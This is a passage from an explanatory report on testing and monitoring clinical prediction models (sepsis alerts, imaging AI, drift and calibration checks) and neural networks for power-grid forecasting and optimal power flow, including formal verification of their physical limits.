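A hospital can do this calculation before buying, using its own sepsis rate and the vendor's sensitivity and specificity. This assumes that the vendor's two figures will be the same at its own site. But across the four systems, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% when sensitivity was held at 60%.

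### Clues that belong to a hospital

Models that read images can also go wrong at a new site because training rewards any pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not it is related to disease.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 5% do. Hospital A's technicians also put a letter in the corner of every image. A model could give a high score to any image with that letter, whatever the lungs looked like. On the combined set it would get an AUROC of 0.72, because most of the pneumonia cases come from hospital A and most of the clear images come from hospital B. Within either hospital its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. At a third hospital, the letter would be absent or would mean something else.

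A real model would probably combine clues like this with actual signs of disease, which would make the problem harder to notice. Testing on held-back images, as developers normally do, does not help if those images come from the same two hospitals. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital does help, and testing on a hospital that supplied no training images is better still.

Conteh and colleagues describe a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that had an AUROC above 0.95 on public image collections. When several hospitals used it, its AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks. The drop could be explained by the model's reliance on local clues, or by real patients being harder to diagnose than those in the public collections. We cannot tell which from these two figures alone. The same review cites a 2025 survey of the field, which found that radiology AI still performs substantially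 worse where patients and data differ from those in training.

### How a hospital can test a model on its own patients

In the easiest test, called *retrospective*, staff run last year's records through the model. They first have to decide what counts as a case, and the choice affects the result. Wong and colleagues counted patients with organ damage for whom clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so their count left out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. If the hospital tunes the model on these records, it needs to test it on later records not used for tuning.

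The number of cases matters more than the number of patients. With 100 sepsis cases, if the measured sensitivity is 60%, the true sensitivity could easily be 50% or 70%. The Tufts hospitals recorded 1,049 cases in 11 weeks. A small rural hospital might need years to collect 100 and would do better to pool its records with similar hospitals.

Old records may also make data seem available earlier than they were. A laboratory result can carry the time when a nurse drew the blood, although the model would not have received it until an hour later. A silent trial avoids this problem because the model works with whatever data reach it at the time. It also prevents clinicians from reacting to the scores, because they do not see them. In the study of four health systems, the alerts were live, so an alert may have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count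 as a sepsis case. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live, so the effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

The results of the silent trial then help the hospital choose a threshold. At Epic's suggested starting score of 25, the model would have caught 62% of the sepsis cases at the Tufts hospitals. It would also have flagged about 4,500 stays in 11 weeks, or 58 a day across the three hospitals, about 50 of them false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many nurses are available to check the flagged patients. The vendor cannot know this, so a hospital should compare the expected number of alerts with its staffing before accepting the default threshold.

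The hospital also needs to check the model's performance in separate groups of patients, because an average can hide poor performance in the group that matters most. At the Tufts hospitals, patients over 69 had more than half of the sepsis cases. The AUROC for these patients was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall, and the model would have flagged almost a third of those who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases, but there were just 54 cases in that group. Results differed little by sex or race. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

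The last step is a limited launch, in which the hospital shows the alerts on one or two wards and compares those wards with others that carry on as before. If it includes enough patients, this comparison can show whether clinicians act on the alerts and whether patients do better as a result, which a silent trial cannot. The study of four health systems was not designed to test whether the model improved patient outcomes, so its good results do not show that it saves lives.

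A hospital can also use a limited launch to test how the alerts fit into staff's work. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at the Tufts hospitals, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered a false alarm early in their stay, and the silence then covered the hours when a warning would have been useful. Neither study tried the silence on real wards, where a nurse might watch a patient more closely after the first alert. Still, silencing repeat alerts changes the system, so a hospital should test that change separately.

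### How many hospitals test their models

In 2025, 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI had at least some models from the company that supplies their records software, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey for 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI linked to their electronic records. Of these, 82% had used their own data to check at least some models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

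Conteh and colleagues give a much lower figure for monitoring in the same year, 58.1% rather than 79%. They took it from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same survey. Both figures cover only hospitals that use the models, so the inclusion of non-users does not explain the gap.

The figures differ in how many of its models a hospital had to monitor to be counted. About 58% of the hospitals monitored all or most of their models and another 20% monitored some or a few, which together give the 79%, allowing for rounding. Huang and colleagues state the stricter cut-off for accuracy checks but omit it from their sentence on monitoring, and the later review repeats the number without it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on the same questions,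 also counts only hospitals that evaluate most or all of their models. The stricter figure is more useful here because a hospital that monitors one model out of ten has no evidence about the other nine.

Conteh and colleagues also say that most hospitals that monitor their models lack continuous drift detection, but the survey's evaluation questions did not cover this. When asked about monitoring, 18% of hospitals answered "don't know", and very few said they did none.

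Testing has become more common. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on a *Health Affairs* study, led by Paige Nong, that used the 2023 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. In 2024 the figures were 71% and 57%, apparently using the same strict cut-off. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after anything from a full silent trial to a brief check in a spreadsheet.

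Hospitals with the most reason to test their models are often the ones that test them least. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Nong points out that rural hospitals and others with few resources tend to buy models off the shelf, and that developers may have designed those models for very different patients.

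## Hospital models whose performance changes after deployment

A model can become less accurate after a hospital has tested it on local patients, even if nobody changes the model, because conditions in the hospital change. The hospital can keep relying on the test result only if the model's performance stays stable.

### What changes around a fixed model

A hospital's patients can change after a model is deployed. When COVID-19 reached US hospitals in early 2020, the hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the daily alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share who triggered an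 alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, so nurses had 43% more alerts to deal with. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of the alerts may have been correct.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which statisticians call *concept drift*. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on records from 2016 and 2017, when its AUROC was 0.860. Over the next six years, its AUROC rose slightly, to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Its performance was worst from 2020 to 2022. The model still ranked patients well by their likelihood of needing a bed, but a manager who planned staffing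 from its totals would have been off by about seven beds a day on average. Doctors may have been admitting a different share of patients with the same symptoms.

Workflow changes alter the data even if the patients and their diseases stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on past scans from five UK screening services. The AI flagged 6.3% of women for further tests when their images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% when they came from a newer one. The two machines scanned different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that image-processing versions and settings also varied across 498 UK machines, but it did not measure their effect on AI.

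Changes in laboratory equipment or test ordering can cause the same problem. If a laboratory buys an analyser that reads slightly higher, and higher readings indicate illness, the model will rate every patient as a little sicker. Or doctors may have ordered a lactate test only when they were worried about a patient, until a new order set (a preset bundle of tests) made it routine. A model that had learned to link having a lactate result with higher risk will now overestimate the risk for many patients.

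### Four systems left unchanged

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C helped outpatient clinics make diagnoses from laboratory results and records. System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during the study.

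Kopanitsa measured calibration by fitting a line of this form:

log odds of the real outcome = intercept + slope × log odds that the model predicted.

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so the difference in risk between patients with high and low scores is smaller than the model predicts. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

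| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D (imaging) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

If the intercept and slope come from the same fit, patients with a 50% risk predicted by System A in the last period had an actual risk of about 41%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%.

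In Systems A and B, calibration worsened first. Their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months, probably not by chance, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, a change that could easily be chance. System C showed a milder version of this pattern. System D did not fit it, because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months and ended with the largest loss of the four. Kopanitsa repeated the analysis with early periods of three and nine months, and on average calibration still changed before discrimination did.

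Calibration can change before AUROC does, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose nurses start to enter vital signs an hour later. The model treats an hour-old heart rate as current, so its predictions are too confident, but it still ranks a very sick patient above a healthy one. AUROC falls once the change affects some patients' scores enough for them to swap places with others in the ranking. This may have happened in System D, where software sometimes failed to extract every measurement from a scan, because a missing measurement changes only that patient's score.

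Kopanitsa also compared calibration with two operational signals, the share of inputs missing when the model ran and the delay before data reached it. When missing inputs were one standard deviation higher, the calibration slope was lower by 0.42 standard deviations in System A, 0.38 in B, 0.24 in C and 0.21 in D. The corresponding figures for data delay were 0.35, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.23, though the System C figure could be due to chance. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Changes in patients' demographics had almost no association with calibration. The operational signals explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patient population, depending on which system Kopanitsa left out of the analysis.

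The operational signals gave earlier warning largely because they are available immediately. Staff can see a missing blood test when the model runs, but outcomes took one to three days to reach the records for System A, up to two weeks for B and up to eight weeks for C. Kopanitsa reports that missing data and delays increased before or alongside the loss of calibration, but not how many weeks earlier. The study also does not report how often these signals rose without a loss of calibration, which a hospital would need to know before setting an alarm.

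These are one author's results from one organisation. Because Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous, other hospitals can't check whether they use the same ones. The study was observational, so it cannot show that missing data caused the decline. Some of the first drop may not be drift, because the records used for testing before deployment may have been more complete than live data. The later fall, such as the drop in System A's calibration slope from 0.88 to 0.71, is better evidence of drift. But Systems A and B, whose calibration fell most, prompted staff to act. If staff prevented some of the emergencies that the models predicted, the models would look overconfident even if their predictions had been right.

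### Models that held up better

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran a model silently at Amsterdam UMC for a year from October 2021. It predicted whether bacteria would grow in emergency patients' blood samples. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, which did not appear in the training data, and the share of patients admitted to the hospital fell by more than normal variation would explain. Yet the AUROC averaged 0.78 over 3,035 visits, in line with earlier tests, and no month fell outside the expected range. The trial was silent, so the model could not have affected its own results. However, the test was not very sensitive, because only about 34 visits a month had a positive culture. The monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without triggering a warning, so a decline like System A's, from 0.82 to 0.78,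 could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used much more data. The researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals and tested them on data from later years, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, much as it did in Kopanitsa's systems, but the models' net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not change significantly. A model can therefore lose some calibration without leading to worse decisions. The researchers, several of whom worked for the health software company Dedalus, used past records, so they did not test how late or missing data would affect the models in live use.

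Some models rank patients well even after many years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) found that a Hong Kong model trained on records from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on records from 2017. But small changes in accuracy can still matter on the ward. According to *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), a sepsis model built on records from 2008 to 2010 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 intensive-care patients when used on patients from 2017 to 2019.

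These studies suggest that a model's ranking of patients often stays accurate longer than its calibration does, so a hospital that tracks only AUROC may notice a problem late. The studies do not give a typical rate of drift that a hospital could assume for its own model.

### Why outcomes are a slow and unreliable guide

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with patients' outcomes. But the hospital has to wait for those outcomes, and the model may have changed them by influencing the patients' care.

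Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care, and misses another 10 who would deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its flags are right. Nurses respond to the flags and prevent 20 of the 40 emergencies. The records then contain 30 emergencies, 20 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 67%, and only 20% of its flags appear to be right. The model looks less accurate as its alerts help nurses prevent more emergencies. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would teach the model that the patients the nurses saved had not been at risk.

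The opposite error occurs when people copy the model's answers. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review, describes a case reported by Day and colleagues in which an AI system influenced how staff classified samples. Those classifications then became part of the retraining data and affected how accurate the new version appeared. The review recommends testing new versions on separate data that humans have reviewed independently.

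Even with prompt and accurate outcomes, a hospital needs enough cases. Suppose the invented bleed detector had a sensitivity of 90% and something has reduced it to 80%. The number of true cases needed to detect the fall is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (in a two-sided test), z₁ is 1.96. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, z₂ is 0.84. This gives

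n = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 86.

A hospital that takes 500 scans a week, of which 1% show bleeding, sees five cases a week. It would need about 17 weeks to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of bleeds the model catches. During that time the model would miss about 17 bleeds, roughly twice as many as it would have missed at 90%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take 316 cases, or more than a year.

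The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If the 90% came from a test of limited size, the hospital would need about 199 cases from before the change and 199 from after it, and collecting the second group would take 40 weeks.

### Faster checks and what they miss

A *control chart* plots a measure over time, with limits that show how much it normally varies. Schinkel and colleagues plotted one point a month, which can reveal a sudden large change but is slow to show a gradual one. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart detects gradual changes better because it adds up small deviations. To use one to detect the fall from 90% to 80%, someone must still find the bleeds that the model misses. The chart's total rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.1) for every miss and falls by 0.12 for every bleed the model catches, without going below zero. Catches soon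 cancel out an occasional miss, but frequent misses push the total over a preset limit.

A hospital can avoid this wait by charting how often the model flags a patient. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography AI silently at two London screening services, with a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, so they changed the threshold. Sensitivity would have taken much longer to measure, because the trial of 9,266 women included only 73 cancers found at screening. The AUROC would not have helped, since it was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But the recall rate varied a lot from week to week, which makes small changes hard to see. The recall rate can also stay the same while a model misses more cancers and raises more false alarms.

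Hospitals can also check whether the data going into a model have changed. One common measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where the sum covers every category of an input. If the share of patients without a lactate result rises from 5% to 15%, the PSI is 0.12. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose investigating any PSI above 0.1. They also propose a review if AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope changes by more than 20%. Applied to the final figures for Kopanitsa's four systems, the AUROC rule would catch Systems B and D, the slope rule would catch A and B, and neither would catch C.

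Checks on a model's inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) gives a small example. When researchers applied an unchanged model to 152 later patients, neither its six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from the original data. The AUROC was good, at 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, well below the ideal of 1.

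Experts can also re-read a random sample of scans, including those that the model did not flag. This measures misses directly, without relying on complaints. But if 1% of scans show bleeding and the model catches 90% of the bleeds, a radiologist would have to re-read about 1,000 unflagged scans to find one miss.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) combined several checks that don't require diagnoses. In *federated monitoring*, each hospital processes its own data and shares only summary results. The researchers simulated this with two commercial AI products and past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Some of them worked for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

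The platform first checked for unusual images and flagged 78 of 898 at one trust. Most of these showed poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. The researchers had chosen the cutoff to flag slightly under a tenth of the images used to set it, so the number of flags does not show whether image quality was getting worse.

The platform also kept a CUSUM chart, adjusted for patients' age and sex, for each finding that the products reported, such as a mass in the chest. Four charts signalled a change. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the signals may be false alarms. The charts also cannot show whether a rise in positive results comes from more disease or a worse model.

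The last check recorded how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's results. The acceptance rate did not change at one trust, while at the other its fitted trend rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. Those readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and it is impossible to tell which from acceptance rates alone.

The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so the checks on images and AI results cover only one trust. The study therefore provides little evidence on the main advantage of federated monitoring, which is pooling cases. Ten hospitals with five bleeds a week each could collect 86 cases in under two weeks, which would help if a vendor's update had made the model less accurate at all of them. But if a new scanner at one hospital reduced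 sensitivity there from 90% to 80%, the pooled figure would fall only to 89%.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Monitoring is hardest when the AI replaces the person who would have found its mistakes. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider systems that report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist. In studies they cite, systems set cautiously caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. At the time of writing, UK rules required a human to sign off every report, so UK hospitals could not use AI this way. One product, from the company Oxipit, already had European approval for autonomous reporting.

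Radiology departments usually look for errors with discrepancy audits, which require a radiologist's report for comparison. Without one, the department might not learn of a missed tumour until the patient came back. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would reveal these errors, because staff report few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has reported as normal. The radiologists and the vendor would first have to agree on what "normal" means, since the lungs of an elderly patient with a chronic disease may look abnormal but have been unchanged for years.

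Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week and 400 of them are abnormal. The AI catches 99% of the abnormal ones and recognises half of the normal ones, so it reports 304 as normal, four of them wrongly. If its sensitivity falls to 98%, it will miss eight a week. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation, radiologists would need to re-read about 780 of the X-rays it reported as normal to detect the change. At 30 a week, this would take 26 weeks. They could do it in under three weeks by re-reading every X-ray it reported as normal, but then the AI would save them no work. The change would be very hard to notice from the AI's output alone, because the share of X-rays reported as normal would rise only from 30.4% to 30.8%.

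## Power grids: keeping AI forecasts and dispatch within physical limits

Grid operators can check some AI outputs immediately, because engineers can write a grid's physical limits as equations. A line can carry only so much current, voltages must stay within a band, and generation must match demand plus losses. A hospital often has to wait for a patient's outcome to learn whether a model was right. The limits claim, that a component stays within its permitted range on inputs nobody tested, is therefore easier to examine on a grid, and engineers can sometimes prove it for small models.

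### What AI does on the grid

Most AI in grid control rooms forecasts or advises. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance planning and demand forecasting as current uses. Uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told the publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

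According to its own *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. It averages the forecasts of seven models. It lists faster dispatch calculations only as a potential use. ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026). PJM, another large US grid operator, concluded from its own trials that AI's potential ["will not be fully realized overnight"].

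AI also advises operators on *topology*, meaning which pieces of equipment connect to each other. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes a simulator in which each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join lines, generators and customers. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the path power takes, which can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. Choosing among the arrangements is difficult because there are so many, up to 2⁵³² for a simulated grid with 118 substations, according to *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022).

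The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes GridOptions as the first decision support for such actions in real control rooms. It offers operators several plans for preventing overloads over the coming day. The operators choose and carry out the plan, so *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes GridOptions as full human control with AI assistance.

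Fault detection with neural networks is at an earlier stage. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by a PES PSRC working group, lists the detection of high-impedance faults as an emerging application. In such a fault, a broken line may lie on dry ground and draw too little current for ordinary protection to detect.

AI that controls equipment directly is easier to find at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, this software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A forecast intended as advice can also affect the grid directly if a dispatch program uses it to help set the output of power stations and nobody reviews it.

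### Forecasts in unusual weather

No equation determines how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. An operator can reject a forecast that is negative or exceeds what the city's wires can carry, but a forecast that passes both checks can still be badly wrong.

A forecast can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on the days that matter most. One that is off by 2% on 360 days of the year and by 15% on the five coldest has an average error of only 2.2%. On a grid with a demand of 50,000 MW, though, a 15% error is 7,500 MW. An operator who keeps 3,000 MW in reserve has three times what an ordinary day requires, but would be 4,500 MW short on each of those five days if the forecast was too low.

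Extreme days are also rare in the training data. If there are five a year, ten years of records contain 50, and the older ones date from when there were fewer data centres and fewer homes had electric heating. RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly. ERCOT runs an additional deep-learning model for some extreme weather, and lists as a potential use a model that would warn operators when the weather makes large forecast errors more likely. Operators buying a forecasting model should therefore ask for a separate error figure for the worst days and the number of those days in the test.

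### Optimal power flow

A dispatch decision is easier to check than a forecast. It comes from a calculation called *optimal power flow*, which finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the grid's physical limits.

Suppose a city needs 100 MW. A distant plant can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line to the city can carry only 60 MW. A plant inside the city charges $50. Ignoring losses, the cheapest safe dispatch is 60 MW from the distant plant and 40 MW from the local one, at a cost of $3,200 an hour.

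A real grid has hundreds or thousands of *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The calculation then takes this form:

minimise the total of cost × output over all generators, subject to

- generation − demand = power leaving along the lines, at every bus;
- current ≤ rating, on every line;
- lowest permitted voltage ≤ voltage ≤ highest permitted voltage, at every bus;
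- minimum output ≤ output ≤ maximum output, for every generator.

Power divides among all the available paths according to the voltages and the properties of the lines, so operators cannot simply send it down a chosen line. The full model, called AC optimal power flow, uses nonlinear equations that are slow to solve. A simplified DC version uses linear equations but leaves out reactive power and changes in voltage magnitude.

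Operators also want the grid to stay within its limits if any one line or generator fails, which adds another set of conditions for every possible failure. ERCOT says this calculation takes so long that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies. In POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says operators evaluate only a handful of scenarios, although there can be billions of plausible ones.

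A neural network can approximate the solution to an AC optimal power flow problem much faster than a conventional program can solve it. Engineers solve the problem conventionally for thousands of demand patterns and train the network to reproduce the solutions. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs on test grids with 57 to 793 buses. The first predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional program then calculates the resulting voltages and line flows. It was 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem conventionally. The second predicts the voltage at every bus and needs no further program, which made it 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

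### How a small average error hides a breach

The cheapest safe answer often lies exactly on a limit, as it does for the city above. If a network's answer is 58 MW from the distant plant, the error wastes $60 an hour. An answer of 62 MW is off by the same amount but overloads the line, and because it costs only $3,140, it looks better than the true optimum. Operators can't tell from the average error or the cost which of the two mistakes a network makes.

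Giraud and colleagues measured the breaches directly on 5,000 demand patterns for each grid. On the 300-bus grid, the ordinary version of the first design had an average line overload of 0.002 in grid engineers' scaled units. The largest was 1.20, about 600 times the average. A conventional program calculated the line flows from the network's settings, so those settings would have caused these overloads on the simulated grid.

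*LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for such networks, scores breaches of power balance and line limits separately from accuracy. It also tests networks on grid layouts they were not trained on. These results are more useful to an operator than accuracy alone, but the main breach score is an average over test cases, so one severe overload among thousands of good answers would barely change it.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers trained four kinds of network on a 500-bus grid, each in two ways. None of the predictions they evaluated satisfied all the physical equations and limits. The tolerance was a millionth of a unit, where one unit is conventionally 100 MW, which is so strict that failing it need not be dangerous. But even for the best of the eight versions,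 the largest imbalance at a bus exceeded about 33 units in one scenario in twenty, counting the worst of 53 equivalent descriptions of each scenario. These were research models trained on a limited budget, so the result does not give a failure rate for commercial products. All the networks were penalized during training for breaking the limits, so the result does show that such a penalty does not make a network obey them.

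### Proving that a limit holds

An engineer can test many cases and still miss a worse one. *Formal verification* instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range.

Many neural networks consist of simple units that calculate max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a very small network predicts the load on a line from the demand in two towns, a and b, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

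y = 0.6 · max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5 · max(0, a − b).

The operator wants to verify that y never exceeds 0.8. A quick method is to bound each term separately. The first can reach 0.6 and the second 0.5, so y cannot exceed 1.1. This bound is above the limit, so it does not prove that y stays within 0.8. It is also higher than y can actually reach, because the two terms cannot reach their maximums together. The first does so only when both towns are at full demand, and the second only when town a is at full demand and town b uses nothing.

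An exact method considers whether each unit is on or off. Within each combination the network is a plain linear formula, which has its maximum at a corner:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.6 | 0.6, at a = b = 1 |
| Off | On | 0.5a − 0.5b | 0.5, at a = 1, b = 0 |
| On | On | 1.1a + 0.1b − 0.6 | 0.6, at a = b = 1 |

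The true maximum is 0.6, so the limit holds for every possible demand in the two towns, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied this idea to neural networks that approximate the DC version of the problem. They gave each unit in the neural network a yes-or-no variable and had an optimisation program search for the inputs that cause the worst breach. The worst breaches could be substantial. The method also shows where they occur. In 24 of 35 evaluations, the worst line overload was on a line connected to the slack bus, where a generator makes up any difference between supply and demand. Errors in the other generators' settings probably accumulate there.

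The exact search becomes very slow as networks grow. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but the largest network Giraud and colleagues used had 750 units, and so up to 2⁷⁵⁰ combinations. The AC equations add more nonlinear terms. Newer tools save time by replacing each bend in a unit with a straight line above it.

In the example, max(0, a + b − 1) is never more than (a + b)/2, and max(0, a − b) is never more than (a − b + 1)/2. Substituting these gives y ≤ 0.55a + 0.05b + 0.25, which is at most 0.85. This bound is much tighter than 1.1 but still above the limit of 0.8, so the tool would report "unknown". It can then split the problem into two cases. Where a is at least b, the second term is exactly a − b and the bound becomes 0.8a − 0.2b, which never exceeds 0.8. Where a is less than b, the second term is zero and y is at most 0.6. The two cases together prove that the limit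 holds, without calculating all four combinations separately.

Giraud and colleagues used a tool of this kind, αβ-CROWN, on networks for the AC problem. They also trained a second version of each network, with a penalty on its worst possible breach as well as on the breaches in its training examples. For the design that predicts every voltage, the table shows how far voltages fall outside the permitted band, as a percentage of normal voltage. The average breach rounded to zero in every case.

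| Buses | Ordinary training: largest in tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Worst-case training: largest in tests | Worst-case training: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies somewhere between the largest breach found in the tests and the proven ceiling, so a breach as large as the ceiling may never occur. The gap between the two is often wide because the straight-line approximations are loose and the researchers limited the computing time. The penalty during training greatly lowered the ceilings, and on the 57-bus grid it made it possible to prove that the network's answers never overload a line. But on the 793-bus grid, a ceiling of 35% is far too high for operators, who normally keep voltages within about 10% of their nominal value.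 Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to come down before wide use. The largest real grids are also much bigger than this, with tens of thousands of buses in their computer models.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof can also describe a state that the grid would never enter. The voltages that the second design predicts imply a demand at each bus that does not quite match the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training increased the average mismatch at individual buses from about 10% to 15% for ordinary power and from 18% to 28% for reactive power. If operators applied the resulting generator settings, the real voltages and flows would differ from those in the proof. The first design avoids this mismatch because a conventional program calculates the true flows. However, the verification tool cannot analyze that program's repeated calculations, so it can certify only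 the generator settings, not the resulting line flows.

The proofs apply only while demand at each bus is between 60% and 100% of its nominal level, so they do not cover a very quiet night or a record cold spell. Giraud and colleagues found that narrowing the range of demand reduced the first design's worst breaches to nearly zero. An operator could therefore accept the network's outputs only within the narrower range and use the conventional calculation outside it.

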